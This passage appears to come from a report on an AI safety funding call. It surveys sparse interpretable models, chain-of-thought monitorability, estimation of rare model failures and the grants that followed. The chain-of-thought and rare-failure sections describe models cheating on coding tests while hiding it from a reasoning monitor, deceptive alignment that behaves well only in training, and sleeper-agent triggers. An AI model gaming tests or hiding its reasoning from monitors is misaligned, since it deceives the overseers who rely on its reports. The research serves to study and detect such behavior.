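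A second circuit determines how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one, because two open brackets average 0.1 among 20 tokens but only 0.025 among 80, which is less than the 0.05 from a single bracket among 20. The researchers confirmed that the full model closed long nested lists incorrectly, and that dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Predicting a fault that the tasks had not revealed is better evidence of understanding than the circuit's size.

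For a given total number of weights, a sparser model is worse at predicting code. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights is both more capable and more interpretable. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar capability. Much of this inefficiency comes from hardware. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second on dense blocks of numbers, but its other circuits, which have to handle scattered weights, can do only about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues concluded that sparse models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities.

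The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore overstates this work's success by listing it among designs that "retain competitive performance at scale". The researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described this as a challenge. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses models with about 416 million weights in total, but their sparsity is much lower, at most 90 percent.

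OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models as one way to avoid the cost. Gao and colleagues first tried this by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with linear maps called bridges that translate between their activations. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The team suggested that the method might be used to decompose only the part of a model's behavior that matters for safety, such as deception or refusal.

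### A comparison with Pythia-70m

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, made almost exactly the comparison the guide asked for. They tested whether a short description can predict when a single weight matters. They set the weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule that picks out such tokens. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. A good rule recovers most of the lost performance, while restoring the weight everywhere else recovers little. The rule can apply to at most half of all tokens, and it has to keep working on ten new samples of text.

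| Model | Training data | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | Simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense story model with the same architecture | Simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | General text | 0.4% |

The gap between the first and last rows is partly due to the difference between code and general text. The two story models are a fairer comparison because they share an architecture and training data, and the sparse one still did about six times better. Removing any one weight from a dense model usually has very little effect, which makes that weight's role hard to describe, but the sparse models also did better among weights with similar effects. Even in the best model, 85 percent of nonzero weights had no reliable description.

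These results meet the guide's interpretability condition better than most work on new architectures, but it is less certain that they meet the capability condition. Gao and colleagues measured capability by how well their models predict Python, which does not show whether the models match Pythia-70m on ordinary text.

Korznikov and colleagues made activations sparse instead of weights. In their five-layer model, each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can affect the output for any token. A language model described 100 of the neurons and used the descriptions to predict which new passages would activate them. It was right 86.6 percent of the time, compared with 60.5 percent for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50 percent for guessing. In their tests, cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to eight required a layer only about 2.3 times as wide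 to keep the loss the same. The model is useful for testing interpretability methods, but it learned only from short children's stories and is much further from the capability that the guide required.

### Steerling-8B

The startup Guide Labs took a different approach with a much larger model, released in February 2026 (Guide Labs, *Steerling-8B*, 2026). Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), put most of its 8 billion parameters in a transformer trained to fill in masked tokens. Between this transformer and the output layer, they inserted a module that represents more than 33,000 concepts with names people can understand. Another channel carries information that these concepts do not cover. The company built the list of concepts from millions of documents and used it to label over a trillion tokens of training text.

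The score for each possible output token is an exact sum of contributions. For example, a score of 5 for "aspirin" might consist of 3 from a concept for pain relief, 1.5 from other concepts and 0.5 from unnamed information. A user can increase or suppress a concept without retraining the model.

Steerling-8B scored within about 10 percent of the average for open models of similar size, which used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. In smaller experiments covering a thousandfold range of computing power, adding the concepts carried a small penalty that stayed constant as scale increased, and the company's measures of interpretability improved. If this holds for larger models, it would answer the main objection to weight sparsity.

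Steerling-8B is far more capable than the guide required, but less of its computation can be explained. The concept module has only 4 percent of the parameters. A user can see that the concept for pain relief raised the score for "aspirin", but not how the transformer activated that concept. The funder's warning about natural language applies here, since naming the last step does not explain the earlier ones. The model could still meet the interpretability condition through a practical use. A good test would be whether suppressing a concept removes an unwanted behavior more reliably than prompting or finetuning does.

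### A model that has to write its reasoning down

The research area on externalizing reasoning is about making models do less inside a forward pass, because people may never understand most of what happens there. Open Philanthropy wanted methods for training a language model that is very weak in a single forward pass but much stronger when it reasons at length in natural language.

The design of transformers makes this plausible. Within a forward pass, each layer can use only the results of earlier layers, so a 50-layer model can do at most 50 layers of computation in sequence. To continue, it has to write a token and start again from the first layer. Over 1,000 tokens, a line of reasoning could run through as many as 50,000 layers, but it would have to pass through the text after every 50. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* builds on a Google DeepMind proposal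 to measure the longest computation a model can do without passing through something readable. An architecture that feeds its activations back into itself, instead of writing tokens, could make that computation much longer.

To measure externalization, researchers can give the same questions to two models and vary how many tokens of reasoning each may write before answering. These results are invented:

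| Reasoning allowed | Conventional model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 12% |
| 500 tokens | 55% | 30% |
| 2,000 tokens | 68% | 55% |
| 8,000 tokens | 74% | 70% |

The gap between the first and last rows is 34 points for the conventional model and 58 for the new one. The new model is slightly less accurate at full length and needs 8,000 tokens to do about as well as the conventional model does with 2,000. The guide's measure, benchmark performance per token generated, accounts for the extra tokens it needs.

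The gap alone can be misleading. If a company improved the conventional model's last score from 74 to 98 percent, the gap would also be 58 points, but the model could still answer 40 percent of the questions without writing anything down. Companies already have good commercial reasons to improve long reasoning, and little reason to weaken the forward pass. Open Philanthropy therefore required proposals to widen the gap more than existing techniques do. Applicants could compare their method with a model that already relies heavily on written reasoning, such as DeepSeek's R1, or do basic research on less capable models. They also had to state a budget, as in the architecture area.

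One suggestion was to have a frontier model insert written reasoning into training text before each hard-to-predict token, until every token needs only simple thinking to predict. A very small model trained on this text might be unable to write coherently without reasoning, but might learn to reason its way to the next token. Another suggestion was to change the training data only for dangerous topics, so that a model could not plan a deception without writing the plan down. This would build on studies of questions that require combining several facts. When the call opened, models could reliably answer such questions only with a chain of thought.

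### What chains of thought reveal

In July 2025, researchers from several major AI companies and other organizations argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) that written reasoning offers a valuable but fragile way to oversee models. They distinguished two reasons why a model might reveal its thinking. It may need to write because the task is too hard for a single forward pass, or it may merely tend to write out its reasoning. Oversight is more secure when the model needs to write, since a model that merely tends to could stop. Models had often written openly about misbehavior, with phrases such as "Let's hack", but the researchers could not tell how much of this writing was necessary for the task.

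They listed several developments that could make reasoning less revealing. Heavier training on final results might let the text drift from ordinary language. Rewarding reasoning that looks good might teach models to leave things out, and new architectures might not need to reason in text. They recommended that developers measure how revealing their models' reasoning is, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model.

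Google DeepMind researchers soon proposed such a measure in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann et al., 2025). A language model rated whether a person could follow a chain of thought and whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Several frontier models scored highly on this measure when tested on difficult benchmarks. The result is encouraging for ordinary use, but a chain can contain a complete argument for an answer and still omit what led the model to it. The paper presents the measure as a complement to tests with models that try to evade monitoring.

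In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) examined whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. They cut off the reasoning at different points, let the model continue many times from each, and measured how much each added passage changed the probability of the original answer. On difficult science questions, only 41.9 percent of the reasoning chains written by OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B had a passage that clearly changed this probability by more than 10 percentage points. In the rest, the model may have largely settled on its answer before writing, or many small steps may have added up. A person reading those chains could easily overestimate how much any one step mattered.

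They also found that training for shorter reasoning makes it less revealing. In ratings much like those of Emmons and colleagues, on a scale from 0 to 4, the same model's average fell from 3.79 to 3.48. The drop is modest, but companies have a strong incentive to save tokens.

Anwar and colleagues then tried to make reasoning more revealing. For each question, the model writes several chains of reasoning, each followed by an answer. The method rewards a chain if it makes its own answer more likely than the other chains do. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2 after each of three others. The average across all four chains is 0.35, so the reward for a one-token answer is ln(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the answer were equally likely after every chain, the reward would be zero. A second term discourages the model from using familiar words with private meanings.

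They tested this on a small coding model that they had trained to cheat on programming tests and hide it from a monitor that read its reasoning. The model cheated 86.3 percent of the time, and the monitor caught only 1.4 percent of these cases. After the new training, the model cheated 26.6 percent of the time and the monitor caught 37.4 percent of these cases, so it still missed most of the cheating. Rewarding longer reasoning instead raised the detection rate to only 3.9 percent, so length was not the main cause of the improvement.

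Results from AI companies are mixed. Anwar and colleagues cite a Google DeepMind report that Gemini 4 Argon generally writes out its reasoning but can withhold information when instructed to. They also note that frontier models have become better at working without a chain of thought, so the need for one now offers less protection. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) therefore calls for tests of which dangerous tasks models can do without written reasoning. A high rating for the written reasoning offers little reassurance if the model could have done the same harm without it.

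These studies measure or protect the written reasoning that models already produce, while the guide's goal was models that can do much less without it. Anwar and colleagues' method comes closest because it makes answers depend more on the text. But it does not reward the model for performing worse without a chain of thought, so it could succeed without meeting the guide's main condition. To meet that condition, a developer would have to give up some of the model's ability to answer immediately, even though that ability makes the model faster and cheaper to use.

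## White-box estimation of rare misbehavior

A developer can estimate how often a model fails by running it on random inputs and counting the failures. This doesn't work for a failure so rare that it probably won't occur in any test of practical size. In the last of the eight areas, Open Philanthropy asked for ways to estimate the probability of such failures using the model's internals.

### Why random sampling fails

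A precise version of the problem needs a model M, a probability distribution D over inputs, and a yes-or-no property C, which equals 1 if an output is bad and 0 otherwise. The task is to estimate

p = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], for a random input x from D

C can be complicated. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) suggests that C could even be a second model's judgment of whether code contains bugs.

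In n random runs, the expected number of failures is np. For small p, the count typically varies by about √(np), so the relative error of the estimate is about

√(np) / np = 1/√(np)

If p is one in a million, reducing the typical error to 10 percent of p requires np = 100, or 100 million runs. With a million runs, the typical error is as large as p. With 10,000 runs, the count will be zero about 99 percent of the time, and we can't use a count of zero to distinguish one in a million from one in a trillion.

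An output this rare can still matter, partly because users supply far more inputs than testers do and the inputs may change. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a strange combination of instructions found in one test input in a billion. If a jailbreak with that combination spreads online, the same model might misbehave in one conversation in a thousand.

The hardest case is deceptive alignment, in which a model looks for clues about whether it is in training and behaves well only during training. Ordinary tests would find few failures in such a model, even if it were very dangerous. ARC, where Wu and Hilton did their work, presented probability estimates as a possible remedy in *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*.

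### A benchmark with known answers

Wu and Hilton chose a simple case in which they could check the estimates. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction. They defined eight input distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters, English words in random order, and tokens from Python code ending in a colon. The tokens in each input are independent, so most inputs are gibberish.

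To measure the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They then selected up to 256 tokens per distribution with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method had a budget of roughly 2¹⁶ (about 65,000) model runs, so random sampling would usually have missed these tokens. To avoid tuning the methods to the test, the researchers developed them on four of the distributions and kept the other four for the end.

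### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, in which failures are more common, and then corrects for the change. If an input has probability d(x) in the original distribution and q(x) in the new one, a failure on that input counts as d(x)/q(x) instead of 1:

estimate = average of C(M(x)) · d(x)/q(x), over inputs x from the new distribution

Suppose a model fails only when two particular tokens appear in two particular positions, and each has a probability of one in 10,000. The true failure probability is then one in 100 million. If we sample from a new distribution that raises each token's probability to one in ten, the model fails on about one input in 100. Each failure gets a weight of (0.0001/0.1)², or one millionth, so the estimate is 0.01 × 0.000001, which equals the true probability. With 65,000 runs there would be about 650 failures and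 a typical error of 4 percent. Ordinary sampling would need about 65 billion runs to be as accurate.

This example assumes that someone already knows which tokens matter. Wu and Hilton tried two ways of finding them. Their independent-token method uses gradients to estimate how much each token in each position raises the score of the target output, then makes the helpful tokens more likely. Their random-walk method, adapted from an algorithm for finding jailbreaks, changes an input one token at a time and favors changes that raise the target's score. It can therefore find tokens that have an effect only in combination.

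### Activation extrapolation

Activation extrapolation needs no example of a failure. Researchers run the model on ordinary inputs, fit a probability distribution to the activations or output scores, and calculate how often that distribution would produce the target output.

Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), the better of Wu and Hilton's two versions, uses the activations just before the output layer. It splits each activation vector into a part a, along a direction chosen for the target token, and a remainder b. It then combines every a with every b, which turns n real samples into n² artificial ones. With 65,000 samples, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations.

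For example, suppose b is a single number and the model outputs the target only if a and b both exceed 5. In 1,000 runs, a exceeds 5 three times and b exceeds 5 twice, but never on the same input, so counting failures gives an estimate of zero. Among the million combinations, 3 × 2 = 6 have both values above 5, so QLD's estimate is six in a million.

The estimate is right only if a and b are independent, but QLD only makes them uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. If extreme values of a and b tend to occur together, the true probability could be much higher than six in a million. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more runs, it improved but leveled off at a worse score than importance sampling's, so the independence assumption was limiting it.

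Their other version, a simple baseline, fits a normal distribution (a bell curve) to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

### The result

If the true probability is p and the estimate is e, the loss is

p/e − ln(p/e) − 1

This loss is zero for a perfect estimate. It depends only on the ratio of p to e, so a tenfold error counts equally for common and rare outputs. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. This asymmetry suits safety work, where underestimating a danger is usually worse than overestimating it.

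An estimate of zero would have an infinite loss, and many of the methods often returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with the formula ae^c + b. They chose a, b and c to minimize the loss on the other tokens in the same distribution. The average losses were:

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
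| Normal distribution fitted to the score gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both kinds of importance sampling beat both kinds of activation extrapolation on average. The random walk did best on the two larger models, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in them. There were exceptions, such as Spanish text, where QLD beat the random walk on all three models. But QLD's advantage over a constant guess shrank from 0.80 in the smallest model to 0.46 in the largest, which is discouraging because the method is meant for models thousands of times larger.

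### What the area asked for

Open Philanthropy nevertheless preferred activation extrapolation to importance sampling, because extrapolation might work when the behavior is too rare, or its trigger too complicated, for a search to find. Importance sampling has to find at least one input that produces the behavior, which can be as hard as finding a jailbreak.

Wu and Hilton illustrated this with a model that outputs a scrambled 256-bit code, the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular hash, so importance sampling would return zero. But the hashes behave like random numbers, so it is easy to estimate that each one has a probability of about 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

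They also hoped that developers could train models to lower the estimated probability of misbehavior. With importance sampling, this is essentially adversarial training, because the estimate comes from failures that the search has found. Activation extrapolation might also reduce failures that nobody has found, but its estimate would have to be much better than QLD's. Otherwise, training could lower the estimate by making the independence assumption less accurate while the failures continued.

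Open Philanthropy set no eligibility criteria for this area, so it did not require black-box baselines, but it listed three preferences. It wanted research in settings where brute-force sampling could check the estimates. It wanted better activation extrapolation, especially if it drew on interpretability, for example by using a model that had already been studied closely or findings about how activations are distributed. To a lesser degree, it wanted better importance sampling, to find out how rare a behavior such methods can reach. One baseline it suggested was adding noise to a model's activations to make rare behavior more common.

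Brute-force sampling can check an estimation method only on behavior common enough to show up in the samples. Confirming an estimate of one in 10¹⁵ to within 10 percent would take 10¹⁷ runs. A method that works at one in a billion might fail at one in 10¹⁵, and only a theory of why it works could give much confidence that it won't. This may be why the request starred this area specifically for researchers with strong theoretical backgrounds.

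The emphasis on theory also helps explain why the area belongs to "trust from first principles" rather than model transparency. People could use a trustworthy estimate of the probability of misbehavior without understanding the model. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a pure form of this approach. ARC expects a full explanation of a network to be in a formal language, possibly as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would use the explanation to calculate the probability.

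### The benchmark without the adjustment

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the benchmark and objected to the adjustment formula. Fitting it requires true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. The formula also helps importance sampling by replacing its estimates of zero, which were common for the rarest tokens, with the sensible small number b. They replaced the loss with one that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

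They also introduced an estimator that breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. Here, the rare event is the target token scoring higher than every other token. Suppose one activation vector in ten brings the target's score within some distance of the highest, one in ten of those brings it closer, and so on. After nine such steps, the probability is one in a billion. At each step, the method discards the vectors that fall short, copies the rest and changes the copies slightly, keeping them plausible under a distribution fitted to real activations.

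The choice of that distribution strongly affected the loss. In tuning, versions based on a normal distribution had a median loss about five times as high as matching versions that allowed more extreme values. This supports the funder's view that better knowledge of activations would improve the estimates, although here the knowledge came from statistics and not from identifying features.

When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat QLD and both kinds of importance sampling on the one- and four-layer models, and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates much more, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu therefore recommended choosing an estimator based on how serious each kind of error is.

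Their results cast some doubt on the original finding that importance sampling performed best. They don't show that activation-based methods work on realistic models, because the networks and inputs were the same as in the original study. Some of the extreme activation vectors may also not correspond to any possible text. The estimates used as true probabilities are imprecise for the rarest events. At a probability of one in a billion, 4.3 billion runs give only about four expected hits, so the typical error is 48 percent.

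### Forecasts from a model's answers

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), released the month the call opened, takes an approach that needs no access to activations. Because a language model can answer the same query in different ways, the method uses each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behavior. If a query produces dangerous instructions once in 10,000 answers, a single test would almost certainly miss them, but the query's elicitation probability would still indicate the risk.

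They then studied how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. Let Q(n) be the level that one query in n exceeds. A result from the statistics of extreme values suggests that, for large n,

−ln Q(n) = A / n^k

The researchers estimate A and k from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a test set. In an invented example, Q(100) is e⁻²⁰, or about one in 485 million, and Q(1,000) is e⁻¹⁶, or about one in nine million. Each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by 0.8, so the forecast is e⁻¹²·⁸, or about one in 360,000, for 10,000 queries and about one in 28,000 for 100,000 queries.

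The main tests used automatically written requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across all the query-set sizes tested, the method underestimated the highest elicitation probability in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical model. Jones and colleagues also pointed out that small risks add up. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63 percent.

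The method works on commercial models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it is a black-box baseline that white-box estimates will have to beat. Its weakness is that it assumes risk grows smoothly from the queries in the test set. A sleeper agent triggered by the year 2024, like Anthropic's, might have negligible elicitation probabilities on every test query from 2023. The model's internals might then contain evidence of the trigger even though the ten highest probabilities would not.

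In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a white-box technique to measure elicitation probabilities with fewer samples. They steered a model away from refusing requests, sampled answers from the steered model, and reweighted each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. Steering often has unwanted side effects, but the reweighting corrects for them as long as the steered model still gives the kinds of harmful answers the original would.

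When Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests. When Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 percent of the requests led to at least one harmful answer. Their steering-based estimates matched brute-force results with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they reported estimating probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Brute-force sampling is a weak check on probabilities that low, since 10,000 samples would contain about one harmful answer. Still, the method is one of the clearer practical uses of steering, and it applies to whole answers from ordinary chat models instead of single tokens from tiny ones.

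### Estimates without running the model

In later work, ARC aims to replace sampling altogether. Its central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for every type of network there is an algorithm that can estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same computing time. If the output is always 0 or 1, this average is the probability that it is 1. The algorithm receives the network's weights and a short explanation of their structure.

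The algorithm also has to be "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it can't assume that the network behaves the same way on unchecked inputs as on checked ones. If a network outputs 1 on each of 100 random inputs, sampling would suggest that it nearly always outputs 1. A mechanistic algorithm would need a reason in the weights to extend that pattern to other inputs. This matters for deceptive alignment, where a model's good behavior on tested inputs may not predict its behavior on others.

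ARC gave a simple example of how structure can help, in which a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of all three is one in 10¹⁸, far too low to estimate by sampling. But about three million runs are enough for a rough estimate of each condition separately, and the three estimates can be multiplied. The danger, as in QLD, is that the conditions may not be independent. If the second and third nearly always accompany the first, the true probability is close to one in a million, and the estimate is too low by a factor of a trillion. ARC's answer, on which the conjecture depends, is that any such connection has a cause in the network, which a complete explanation would include.

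By May 2026, ARC had an algorithm for networks with random weights. The basic calculation is easy for one neuron. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1, then 3x₁ + 4x₂ is also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of √(9 + 16) = 5. If a neuron computes this sum and replaces negative values with zero, we can calculate its average output, 5/√(2π) or about 2, without trying any inputs. After the first layer, the activations are no longer normally distributed, so the algorithm also tracks cumulants, which are numbers that describe a distribution. The first two are the mean and variance, and the rest measure how the distribution departs from a normal one.

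In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues tested this on networks with 256 neurons in each layer. With four hidden layers, the best versions were about 10 to 100 times as efficient as sampling. They did especially well on rare events. Using as much computation as 5,695 random runs, the algorithm estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30 percent. The formula for sampling error implies that sampling would need about six million runs to match that.

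The advantage shrinks in deeper networks, and with eight hidden layers the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The comparisons count arithmetic operations rather than running time. The algorithms often took longer to run than sampling because the researchers had made no serious attempt to optimize them.

Training is a larger obstacle. The algorithm tracks the simplest departures from a normal distribution, which are the most important ones in a random network. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular complicated departures much more important. ARC hopes to give the algorithm advice about which ones to track and to update that advice at every training step. This is hard even for the tiny networks in ARC's AlgZoo. An ARC researcher wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that ARC did not yet fully understand a single nontrivial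 example of turning a network's structure into such advice, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

### Choosing the input distribution

All these estimates depend on the distribution of inputs, which someone has to choose before knowing what users will type. But if no input becomes more than k times as likely in deployment, the probability of failure there is at most k times p. An accurate estimate of one in a billion would therefore guarantee a rate of at most one in a thousand, even if some inputs became a million times as likely. A million random tests without a failure would show only that p is probably below about three in a million, which is too high to limit the failure rate after the same change.

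The guarantee is useless for inputs that the chosen distribution almost never produces. Wu and Hilton proposed using a distribution wide enough to give every input that could occur in deployment at least a small probability. But widening the distribution makes each input rarer. If every token in their models' 48,262-token vocabulary is equally likely, a particular ten-token trigger has a probability of about one in 10⁴⁷, and an estimate would have to be accurate at that level to reveal it. Harmless accidents could easily be more common than the trigger, so Wu and Hilton added that the definition of a catastrophe would have to exclude anything a model could do by accident.

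They also suggested generating the inputs with another language model, which would make realistic triggers far more likely. If each of the ten tokens had a one in 100 chance of following the ones before it, the trigger's probability would be one in 10²⁰. But a phrase to which the generating model assigns almost no probability, such as a jailbreak made of apparent nonsense, would still almost never appear. Small differences in wording also matter, since Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewrites of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

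Developers could instead learn the distribution from records of real conversations. Jones and colleagues hoped that past queries would often represent future ones, but did not test what happens when they don't. ARC accepts learning about inputs from samples, though it does not trust samples of the model's behavior. Training may have shaped the model to look good to its developers, but the world's inputs are not designed to deceive them. This argument is weaker for inputs from people trying to break the model.

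ARC has done little concrete work on this problem, and rare events make it harder. Suppose a model fails when some normally distributed property of its input is more than five standard deviations above average, which happens about three times in ten million. If a developer overestimates the standard deviation by 10 percent, the estimated failure rate is almost ten times too high, even if the analysis of the model itself is perfect.

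## What was funded after the call

Open Philanthropy described in detail what it wanted from applicants in the eight areas, but much less is public about who received money. Its spending totals cover far more than interpretability, and very few grants can be publicly traced to the call.

### The totals

The technical AI safety team behind the call made $40 million in grants in 2024. It expected to make more than $130 million in 2025, according to a November 2025 job notice, Coefficient Giving's *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety* (2025). That same month, team member Jake Mendel put the figure at over $140 million in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025). MATS, a training program that offers placements with the team, later put it at more than $150 million in *Coefficient Giving —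 Technical AI Safety*.

Some reported figures are larger because the funder publishes a combined total for technical safety, security and field-building. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), this total was $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, and the funder was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

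None of these figures is a total for the call or for interpretability. The team's 2024 total happens to match the roughly $40 million that Open Philanthropy planned to spend on the call, but it covers the year before the call opened. The closest figure for interpretability is also from 2024. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (22tom, 2024), an outside analysis, counted $28 million in technical safety grants up to October and found that 68 percent of the money went to evaluations and benchmarking. The other $9 million or so went to interpretability and all the remaining subjects combined.

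Much of the new money since then went to a few organizations, so the growth doesn't show that interpretability received more. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. The grant to Resolution is four times what Open Philanthropy had planned to spend on the entire call.

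### Grants with a visible link to the call

The grant most clearly linked to the call isn't specifically for interpretability. Good Ventures, the foundation of Open Philanthropy's main funders, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, lists $1.1 million for Redwood Research to work with outside researchers on projects related to the call. According to the entry, the grant came through a request for proposals on technical AI safety research. Redwood could have used the money in any of the call's 21 research areas.

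Open Philanthropy may also have funded work on basic limitations of transformers through the call. The funding directory Granted AI lists this subject and AI agents that operate computers among the topics Open Philanthropy has supported through its AI safety research grants. One such limitation is failure at multi-hop reasoning, which means combining several facts to answer a question. A model might know who wrote a song and where that person was born, yet fail to name the birthplace of the song's writer. Research on these failures is probably closest to externalizing reasoning, where Open Philanthropy suggested building on studies of multi-hop questions. It would also fit the toy model area if it explains the failures with small networks.

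Other grants clearly support interpretability or related work, but their descriptions don't mention the call.

| Recipient | Amount | Subject | Closest area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christopher Potts, Stanford University | $743,500 | Interpretability in general | Unclear |
| Atticus Geiger's research group | $737,000 over two years | Interpretability research, course materials and mentoring | Unclear |
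| Sarah Wiegreffe, University of Maryland | $270,000 | Whether models' reasoning will stay transparent | Externalizing reasoning |
| Emma Pierson, University of California, Berkeley | Not given | Properties of prompts that cause harmful answers | Applications of white-box techniques |

The Stanford grant, which Good Ventures also lists, could have come from the call. Longterm Wiki's *Grant* (2026) dates it to April 2025. Under the call's planned timetable, someone who applied in early February could only just have received a grant by then. But Open Philanthropy also funded interpretability outside the call. It listed the grant to Geiger, who led the development of distributed alignment search, before applications closed.

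Wiegreffe's grant came a year after the deadline. University of Maryland's *Sarah Wiegreffe Receives Grant to Stress-Test the Future of AI Transparency* (2026) describes a plan to test whether future models might learn to skip the step of writing out an explanation. The plan fits the topic of the externalizing reasoning area better than it fits the area's main condition, a training method that makes a model depend more on written reasoning. It would also suit a starred area outside the eight, on whether models hide extra meaning in their chains of thought.

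At Berkeley, Pierson had developed a technique called HypotheSAEs, which finds features in text and uses a language model to turn them into testable hypotheses. From restaurant reviews, for example, it might produce the hypothesis that mentions of quick service go with higher scores. According to the grant description on Longterm Wiki, the new project applies the technique to prompts to find which of their properties cause models to give harmful responses. This is similar to the search for adversarial inputs in the applications area. Pierson may also try Matryoshka SAEs or transcoders in place of the original SAEs.

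Acknowledgments in research papers are even harder to connect to the call. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), which fits the interpretability benchmarks area, credits Coefficient Giving with supporting four of its authors but also lists eight other funders. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026) thanks Coefficient Giving along with a fellowship and two training programs. It is relevant to activation monitoring because a model that can control its own activations might be able to hide from a probe. Neither acknowledgment identifies a particular grant.

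These cases are probably a small part of what the funder supported. The three amounts in the table total about $1.75 million. A fellow grantmaker, commenting on Mendel's post, credited Mendel with funding dozens of projects, apparently in interpretability and theory, many by researchers who would not otherwise have worked on AI safety. The traceable grants are therefore too few to show which of the eight areas received the most money, or whether the starred ones did better than the rest.

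### How the text shaped the proposals

Mendel, previously a research scientist at Apollo Research, had joined the team about a year before writing the post. He spent most of his time trying to get better proposals by writing calls, suggesting research topics to promising people, and steering applicants toward more ambitious or better-targeted plans. He contributed to the interpretability and theory sections of the 2025 call.

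The fellow grantmaker thought those sections had drawn better proposals than the grantmaker's own versions would have. The grantmaker also thought fewer grants would have been made in these fields without Mendel, because Mendel could evaluate proposals faster and was more comfortable defending them to others.

This judgment comes from a colleague, in a discussion meant to attract job applicants, and nobody can compare the proposals with those that a different text would have drawn. It is still plausible, because the criteria could improve a project before a grantmaker read about it. Someone with a vague plan to improve SAEs had to decide which SAE limitations to address before writing a proposal, and someone with a new probe had to choose a strong baseline.

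In late 2024, before the call opened, Jason Gross asked Mendel for $10,000 to cover the computing power for an experiment. Mendel encouraged him to plan something larger, and eventually gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million. The two had earlier done interpretability research on compact proofs about toy networks. With Mendel's advice and funding, they went on to found Theorem, a startup in another field. It works on formal software verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification.

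### Three grantmakers

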